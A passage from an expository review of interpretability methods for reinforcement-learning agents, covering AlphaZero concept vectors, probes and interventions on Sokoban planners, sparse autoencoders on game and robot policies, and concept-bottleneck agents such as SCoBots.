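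- **Novelty.** They rebuilt each vector from the main directions of variation in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and again from those for human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%.

The novelty test compares a concept with a sample of human games, which is a narrower standard than everything that chess players know.

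Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
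|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, most players would use a rook to press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

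Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The study had no comparison group that learned from unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas.

The study also leaves open whether AlphaZero's own choices depend on the new vectors. Teachability shows that the positions selected by a vector have something learnable in common. An earlier version, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), includes a more direct test, in which they moved the activations towards a concept vector:

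z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ (‖z‖/‖v‖) v,

where α and β set the size of the change. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on the matching theme, and the gain was largest for the vectors that best predicted their concept on held-out positions. But these vectors came from puzzles that people had labelled by strategic theme, so the test supports the method more than it supports any particular new concept.

### Decoding the plans of a Sokoban agent

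Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined probes and interventions to test whether a model-free agent, which learns without an explicit model of how the environment responds to its actions, can still plan. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result to guide what it does.

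The environment was Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent tested, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three recurrent layers. Each layer has a memory, called the cell state, laid out like the board with 32 numbers for each square. The network updates these memories in three "ticks" before each action. Earlier work had shown that such agents solve more levels when given extra time before moving, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

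Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and defined two concepts for each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended. They fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

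A 1×1 probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers stored for that square, using 5 × 32 = 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also uses the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. For comparison, the researchers fitted probes of both sizes to the raw observation, which has seven numbers per square.

Most squares have the label "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If 90% of squares had that label, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. The researchers therefore used macro F1. The F1 score of a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct and R is the share of squares in that class that the probe labels correctly. Macro F1 averages these scores over the five classes, so the probe in this example would get 0.19.

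The probes on the cell state did far better than those on the raw observation at all three layers. Including neighbouring squares helped the raw-observation probes considerably but hardly helped the cell-state probes. The agent therefore stores its prediction for a square in the part of its memory that corresponds to that square.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when it turned out to be blocked. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning algorithm that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

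The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1, averaged over 1,000 episodes, rose over these ticks. The labels record what the agent eventually did, so this rise shows that the decoded plan came closer to the agent's later behaviour, but not necessarily that the plan improved. Training checkpoints provide some evidence about whether it did, because the agent began to solve more levels with extra time only once the probes could decode the two concepts well.

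### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

The probes also supply the vectors for an intervention. For each class k, a 1×1 probe has a weight vector wₖ with 32 entries, and the score for that class is wₖ·g, where g is the square's part of the cell state. Bush and colleagues set

g′ = g + wₖ.

The score for class k becomes wₖ·g + ‖wₖ‖², so the probe gives that class a higher probability for the square. If the agent gets its plan from the same activations, its behaviour should change too.

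The researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set, the routes led the agent to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the other, they led a box to its target. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each set had 25 handmade levels, which they expanded to 200 by rotating and reflecting them.

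The table gives the success rate at each layer for vectors from trained probes and for random vectors of similar length. The figures are means over five probes, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
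| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors worked consistently, but results for the random ones varied widely. At layer 3, the five random success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one vector redirected the agent in well over half the levels. Perhaps any strong enough disturbance on the short route makes the agent avoid it and take the long route, the only alternative. The box levels at layer 3 give clearer evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there, while trained ones worked four times in five.

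The decoded plan usually changed along with the behaviour. After the intervention, the arrows traced the long route, which suggests the agent had formed a new plan rather than being pushed off course one step at a time. In further tests, Bush and colleagues used the vectors to guide the agent towards solutions in levels it normally failed.

### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another DRC network of the same design, trained on colour images of 10×10 boards. They inspected each of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state instead of fitting probes. A channel is a grid with one number per square. They found 59 "path channels", of which 20 mark the future path of a box in one direction, 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the remaining 37, some hold the next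 action or the locations of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

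Because the plan sits in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the network's weights build it. These weights form convolutional filters, or kernels, which build a plan in four stages:

1. Kernels that read the image activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. "Plan extension kernels" lengthen these segments at each tick. If a square is active in a "right" channel, a forward kernel activates the square to its right. Backward kernels do the reverse from the targets, and weaker turning kernels pass activation to a channel for another direction.
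3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each inhibits the other until the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that carry out the last stage left both routes active. The researchers also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which let the network sustain longer paths and solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other trained networks.

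This account confirms much of what Bush and colleagues inferred from their arrows, including the square-by-square plan, the search from both ends and the pruning of blocked routes. It also explains why the agent prefers short routes. The agent loses 0.1 reward with every step, but its path channels do not seem to record a route's length. The agent chooses short routes because their segments meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

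Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts behaviour but is not quite the one that causes it, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the path channels. They measured how often an intervention made the agent take a chosen alternative action, across 10,000 moments of play. For the agent's own movement, editing the path channels worked 53.2% of the time and using probe vectors worked 20.7% of the time. For boxes, the gap was much smaller, at 86.3% ± 2.1 and 82.5% ± 2.5. These figures do not contradict the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues report, which comes from a different network and counts whole routes instead of single actions.

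### The choice of concepts, levels and networks

A probe can only detect concepts that researchers have labeled. Bush and colleagues labeled each square with the direction of the next box push from it. But two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions, and Taufeeque and colleagues found separate long-term channels that hold the later move until the first box has passed. The original labels omit that later move, so even a perfect probe would have missed part of the plan. Sparse autoencoders depend less on the researcher because they learn features from the activations without a list of concepts, although people still have to interpret the features.

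The test levels were also chosen to make the result easy to see. In a level with exactly two routes, blocking one leaves only the other. The 200 levels in each set are also variants of only 25 designs. Ordinary Sokoban levels offer many partial plans that interact, and success there would be stronger evidence that the vectors control the plan in general.

Both networks have a memory laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan for each square. AlphaZero's network similarly has 256 activations for each square of the chessboard. If a network keeps its memory in a single unstructured vector, researchers can't use its layout to tell where to look. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

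Later work probes policies outside grid worlds. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for their own plans and for their predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits linear probes to a robot policy built on a vision-language model to monitor the robot while it works. Such a monitor can be useful even if the policy ignores the decoded information, as long as the probe keeps predicting correctly in new situations.

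## Splitting an agent's activations into sparse features

Researchers can also search an agent's activations for directions that each respond to one thing, then work out what that thing is. They can use several of these directions, or features, to describe one state as containing a coin, an enemy and a wall, whereas clustering puts each state into a single group.

### Factorising the activations of a CoinRun agent

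Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Understanding RL Vision* with an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. The agent's convolutional network took one 64×64 image at a time as input and had no memory. It chose actions and estimated the value of each state, which is roughly the probability of finishing the level because only the coin earns a reward.

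The researchers studied the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. They first calculated how much each activation contributes to the value estimate, with a method called integrated gradients. If a is the layer's activations and F(a) is the value that the rest of the network computes from them, activation i contributes

aᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(ta) dt.

The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). The researchers put the contributions from a few thousand images into a matrix, with one row per image position and one column per channel, and separated the positive and negative parts. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a matrix M as a product WH, where W and H have no negative entries and H has only a few rows. Each row of H is a direction in the space of channels, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position.

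The researchers named each direction by looking at the image patches where it responded most. When they used four directions, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right. The features also explained some errors. For example, the value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

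Hilton and colleagues tested two of the labels by editing the network. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes the component along v from the activations before that layer uses them. If the buzzsaw label is right, an agent without that feature should hit more buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

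| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had their intended effects. The third figure in the last row may have risen because enemies can change direction. But the edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. For comparison, when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Repeated editing achieved at most about 50% blindness without harming other abilities, so the network has ways of detecting buzzsaws that the factorisation missed.

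The features' contributions to the value estimate can also be ambiguous. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. A large contribution from the coin feature therefore does not show what the agent would do if someone moved the coin away from the wall.

More of the features were interpretable when agents trained on more levels. Two researchers judged about 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 fixed levels, and about 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The share of unseen levels that the agents completed also rose, from 63% to 99%. Hilton and colleagues suggest that diverse training leads to interpretable features because the agent can no longer memorise levels. They call this hypothesis highly unproven, partly because the judges could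 sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

The NMF directions lay close to single channels, so the method mostly picked out the channels that mattered. This works well only if each channel responds to one kind of thing, but the coin direction also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen that indicates the agent is moving right at full speed. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

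The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a sum x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ, where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the hypothesis to robot policies. A layer has far fewer coordinates than the policy has quantities to represent, so each coordinate mixes many quantities, and a quantity such as the gripper's action spreads over several coordinates.

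Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent a key, a door and an enemy. It can use three directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for the key, (−½, √3/2) for the door and (−½, −√3/2) for the enemy. The first neuron responds to all three objects. The layer's activation vector x is the sum of the directions of the objects present. If only the key is present, the dot product of x with the key's direction is 1, and with each of the others it is −½, which a threshold at zero removes. If the key and door are both present, x is (½, √3/2) and its dot product with each of their directions is only ½. If all three are present, the directions cancel and x is zero, just as on an empty screen. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once.

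### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions from a large sample of activations, without labels. Its encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code z usually has many more entries than x, whereas NMF reduced 32 channels to a handful of directions. Each column dⱼ of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form a dictionary. Training minimises

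‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most entries of the code to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The penalty also shrinks the entries that stay active. For a single feature of strength a, whose direction has length 1, the SAE minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2 instead of a. Top-K SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty, keeping the K largest entries and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some states can use more features than others.

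An SAE trained for sparsity can still learn the wrong dictionary. If the key and door often appear together, an SAE with a spare entry can store the sum of their vectors, (½, √3/2), as a separate feature. This vector also has length 1, so the SAE can describe a state with both objects using one entry of size 1 instead of two, which halves the L1 penalty. The two objects then look like a single feature, although the network represents them separately.

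### Training the features to predict actions

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The agent clears a board of nine objects by moving each to one of four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to one of two hidden rules. Circles, stars, squares and triangles belong in buckets 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the first rule, and in buckets 1, 3, 0 and 2 under the second. The agent is a small transformer whose input includes up to eight earlier moves and their results, but not the rule. The agent learned first from a scripted program's moves and then by reinforcement learning. After training, it often tries one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects its move.

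The researchers saved the agent's activations h at each decision, along with its logits ℓ, the scores that the policy turns into action probabilities. Their SAE minimises

‖D(E(h)) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖², with α = 0.1.

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder, z = E(h), and G is a linear layer that learns to predict the logits from the code. An ordinary SAE treats errors in all directions alike, so it can drop a small difference in the activations that decides the action. The added term penalises dropping it. In the earlier corridor network, the action depends on the key activation but not the cell activation, so the term would penalise losing only the key activation. However, a feature may now appear because it helps G predict actions, so a match between features and actions is weaker evidence about the agent's own representation.

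Tan and colleagues compared the features with labels for the shape and bucket that the agent chose. For each label, they selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. On 10,000 held-out decisions, at least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions with a given shape and in all of those with a given bucket. But when any feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because each extra feature adds false positives. The added term also trains the SAE to predict the agent's action, which includes the bucket.

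Some individual features reveal more about the strategy. One is active at the start of episodes in which the agent sends circles to bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing the second rule. Another is active when the agent sends squares to bucket 2. Those moves consistently succeed, which suggests that the agent makes them after settling on the first rule. Tan and colleagues checked these interpretations against recorded episodes but did not intervene on the features.

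### Removing and amplifying features in robot policies

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output robot movements. They learn mostly from demonstrations instead of rewards, but researchers can apply SAEs to them in the same way.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested two such policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, on simulated tasks after replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA builds each movement from seven numbers, each with 256 possible values, so small errors can change the selected values and accumulate until the robot stalls. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded more than 95%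 of the time at every layer tested.

The residual x − x̂, the part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct, can therefore be tiny and still matter to the policy. Similarly, in the CoinRun study, a large part of the contributions to the value estimate on unusual frames often lay outside the NMF directions.

Jin and colleagues therefore left the residual in place when they edited features. To scale feature j by a factor s, they added (s − 1)zⱼdⱼ to the activations, so s = 0 removes the feature. They ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at key moments in the robot gripper's path, such as when it reached an object. The table compares success rates after removing one feature at a time, averaged over the top few features in each ranking. The "action expert" is the part of π0.5 that generates movements.

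| Part of the policy | No edit | Changes at key moments | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Many of these features clearly affect behaviour, but a fall in success when they are removed is weak evidence of what they represent, because removing features chosen for one task harmed other tasks almost as much. Milder edits were more informative. Amplifying one feature in the action expert by a factor of 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still succeeded in all 30 trials. However, that feature came from the random sample, not the ranking. On a real robot, suppressing selected features moved the arm farther from the coloured chips named in the instruction, but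 the researchers could not yet reliably control which colour it approached.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which draws on more than 520 SAEs, describes a problem like the merged key and door. Every learned feature mixes an object with its location in training, so steering a feature cannot show whether the robot follows the object or goes to a familiar place. Copying whole activations gave a clearer answer. When the researchers copied activations from one task into π0.5 during another, the robot followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though its camera showed the second task's scene.

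Steering need not be constant, either. *SteerAct* (2026) uses a feature's recent activity to adjust the steering as the robot works.

### Predicting when a robot will fail

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used SAE features to predict whether OpenVLA would complete a task. They recorded 500 attempts, about half of them successful. They also restarted the simulator from saved states to estimate each failure's point of no return, after which the policy had at most a 10% chance of recovering.

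Before that point, the SAE predictor gave a failing attempt a higher risk than a successful one 71% of the time. A predictor using raw activations did so 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the confidence intervals for the two predictors overlap widely. The SAE predictor caught only a third of failures in time at an alarm threshold that produced false alarms in 14% of successful attempts.

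The main benefit of the features is that people can inspect them. One feature was highly active while the robot hovered almost motionless near an object, and 29 of the 30 attempts in which it was most active failed. Two others among the features most associated with failure need more cautious interpretation. Their descriptions concern putting two moka pots on a stove, a task at which OpenVLA succeeds only 12% of the time, so a feature that merely detected moka pots would also predict failure. Rogers and colleagues did not edit the features to test whether they contribute to the failures.

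*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven robot policies by sorting their SAE features into those that describe the present, predict the future or memorise particular episodes. Policies that generate a future scene before choosing an action had the clearest predictive features. The sorting relies on statistical associations, so it does not show that these policies use their predictions to choose actions.

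### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, where each action is a piece of text called a token. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the features of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it learned to solve mathematics problems. Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so they trained one top-K SAE on activations from the original model and all later checkpoints. This let them measure each feature's drift, its average activity at the end of training minus its average at the start.

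Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps, while those that became less active responded more to the content of the problems. This suggested that training mainly changed how the model presents its answers.

To test this, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% after training. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, and random directions did not produce the same peak. The features therefore changed behaviour in line with their labels. Longer training did raise mathematical accuracy regardless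 of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

*SAEPO* (2026) uses features from a fixed SAE during training to determine how much credit each token gets for the final reward.

### Doubts about whether the features are real

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, the top-K design, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common directions, so SAEs may miss the rare feature behind an agent's rare failure.

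They also compared SAEs trained on language models with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some of the weights at random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on standard tests:

- **Interpretability:** 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This score measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict when the feature is active.
- **Detecting concepts with single features:** 0.69, compared with 0.72.
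- **Editing one fact without changing others:** 0.73, compared with 0.72.

The strongest of these versions, however, was only partly random, because its directions could move until their cosine similarity with their starting points fell to 0.8. A direction that moves this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the explained variance in one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues also present them as a criticism of evaluation methods.

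They point out that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. This could also happen in Tan and colleagues' SAE for the Game of Hidden Rules, which has more than 8,700 features for 256 activations. A comparison with a random dictionary would show how many of its matches are meaningful.

The tests may not even rank SAEs reliably. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard collection. On two of them, an SAE's score could fall as it trained. Chanin also trained four similar SAE variants from three random seeds each. The variants differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

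Korznikov and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. As with disentangled representations, many codes can fit the same activations, so a feature that appears in only one run may not be a natural part of the agent's representation.

### Using features to suggest hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. In one large comparison, classifiers using SAE features detected known concepts in text no better than those using the original activations. This makes sense, since a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original. In another comparison, prompting and fine-tuning steered language models better than SAE features did, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.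 After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAEs. Anthropic's team has also shifted from seeking complete accounts of networks to research that can help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

In those tests, the researcher already knew which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when nobody does, because SAEs produce a list of candidates. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly treats the features SAEs find in image models as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

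This is a reasonable way to use SAEs on agents, because a feature can suggest an explanation even if another SAE would divide the activations differently, provided that researchers then test the explanation on the agent. Du and colleagues tested theirs by steering the original model with the formatting features. The feature that is active when OpenVLA's robot hovers near an object needs a similar test. If removing the feature gets the robot moving again, it probably helps cause the stall; if not, it may only reflect that the robot has stopped.

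## Agents that must decide through named concepts

Researchers can build readable structure into an agent's network from the start, instead of using probes or sparse autoencoders to look for it after training. They name a set of concepts, give the network a narrow layer (a concept bottleneck) with one output per concept, and make the network choose its action from those outputs alone.

### How a concept bottleneck works

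The idea comes from image classification, where a network might first predict features such as a bird's wing colour and then use only these predictions to name the species. For an agent, the policy splits into two functions:

c = g(s) and a = f(c), so π(s) = f(g(s)).

The concept predictor g turns the observation s into concept values c, and f turns those values into an action. In the corridor, g might output whether the agent carries the key, and f would output "right" if it does and "left" if not. A user can read the concept values at any step, or overwrite one and see what the agent does.

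Training needs a loss for each part. The concept loss L_C adds up the errors of the single concepts, usually the squared error for a number and a log loss for a yes-or-no concept. The simplest method trains g and f together by minimising

L = L_RL + λL_C,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and λ sets the weight of the concepts. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains teams of agents in this way and stores each concept's label and prediction alongside the usual record of states, actions and rewards. Researchers can also train g first, freeze it, and then train f on the reward. In that case the reward cannot change what g outputs.

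Both methods need the true concept values for many states. In a game or simulator, a program can often read them from source code or memory. Elsewhere, people or another model have to label the states.

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to play a form of tag in which defenders keep attackers away from a goal and remove them by tagging them. The concepts included whether an attacker was within tagging range and the attackers' strategy, meaning whether they were coming from the left or the right. These concepts influenced the defenders' behaviour in the way their names suggest. When the researchers forced the range concept to "yes", the defenders tried to tag far more often, and when they forced the strategy concept to "left", the defenders moved left.

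### Saving labels

Training g and f together takes a label for every state the agent meets, which means millions of labels. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this number by repeating three steps:

1. Let the current policy play and keep a random selection of the states, because consecutive states are nearly identical.
2. Train several concept predictors on the labels collected so far, and request new labels where the predictors disagree most. If three of five predictors say that a door is open and two say that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
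3. Train g on all the labels, freeze it, and train f on the reward. The improved policy then reaches new states, which supply the next round of labels.

The researchers tested the method on images from five environments. With exact labels, the agents earned nearly as much reward as agents given the true concepts could earn. The researchers also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, supply the labels. The table compares the number of labels the method used with the number joint training used, and gives the share of the maximum reward that agents earned with GPT-4o's labels.

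| Environment | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, joint training | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 4 million | under 25% |
| DoorKey (fetching a key to open a door) | 300 | 4 million | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles (avoiding moving objects) | 300 | 1 million | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | under 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | under 25% |

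GPT-4o did badly where a concept was an exact position or speed. Newer models may label such concepts better.

An agent can also earn a high reward with inaccurate concept values. In Pong, the researchers kept adding labels after the agent had reached 99% of the maximum reward, because they also wanted the concept error below 25%. Many of the errors may have been small, since the concepts have hundreds of possible values and only an exact match counted as correct.

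*CDE* (2025) criticises such methods because someone must define new concepts for each environment. It uses outlines of the objects in an image instead, and treats a vision-language model's output as a noisy training signal.

### Prototypes instead of concepts

A prototype policy explains an action by pointing to a similar example. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) starts from a trained agent and freezes its encoder F. People then choose example states, the prototypes, and set by hand a weight W that links each one to part of the action. The policy computes each part of the action as

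a = Σₚ Wₚ · sim(H(F(s)), H(F(p))),

where the sum runs over the prototypes p for that part and sim measures similarity. Only the layer H learns, by imitating the original agent. In the corridor, if the current state had a similarity of 0.9 to the prototype for "right" and 0.2 to the prototype for "left", with both weights equal to 1, the agent would go right.

Choosing the examples takes human work, but *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects them automatically from the agent's recorded play. *Prism* (2026) uses no examples. It groups a trained agent's activations into clusters with k-means and trains a new policy that receives only the current state's cluster number. For an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board, this replaces 128 activations with a single number.

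These methods need no concept labels, but their explanations are less specific. A learned layer measures the similarity, so a user can see that two states count as alike but not in what respect. Someone also has to name the clusters afterwards, which carries the risks described for the Jumper and Ninja agents.

### SCoBots: objects, relations and a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that use several bottlenecks in a row. They call them successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, and tested them on nine Atari games. A SCoBot gets from the screen to an action as follows:

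1. **Objects.** An extractor lists the objects in the latest frames with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. **Relations.** Fixed formulas compute relations from this list, including the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's speed, and the point where one object will cross another's path.
3. **Action.** A small network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these numbers, over 20 million frames of play.
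4. **Tree.** VIPER, a method for copying a policy into a decision tree, replaces the small network.

The resulting explanations are short. In one state of a skiing game, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

The relations matter most for the tree, which tests one number at a time. One test on the ball's height minus the paddle's height shows which is higher, but a tree that receives only the two heights needs many tests to approximate the same comparison. When the researchers removed the relations, the trees did worse on six of the nine games. Object-based agents that kept their neural network, which can compute the differences internally, did noticeably worse on only one.

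People can also guide a SCoBot before training by deleting concepts they consider irrelevant or by using concepts to define extra rewards. The table gives average scores for six of the games. The deep agents learned from pixels.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
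| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

Deciding through concepts did not generally lower the scores, but the deep agents may be a weak comparison. The researchers' own deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo with an older version of the games and a common limit on the size of rewards. Guidance can also do harm, as in Boxing, where the guided agents could not see the objects' previous positions, among other things, and scored much lower than the unguided ones.

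### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, the agent and an enemy controlled by the game each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. When Delfosse and colleagues inspected the tree of an unguided SCoBot, they found that it based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball.

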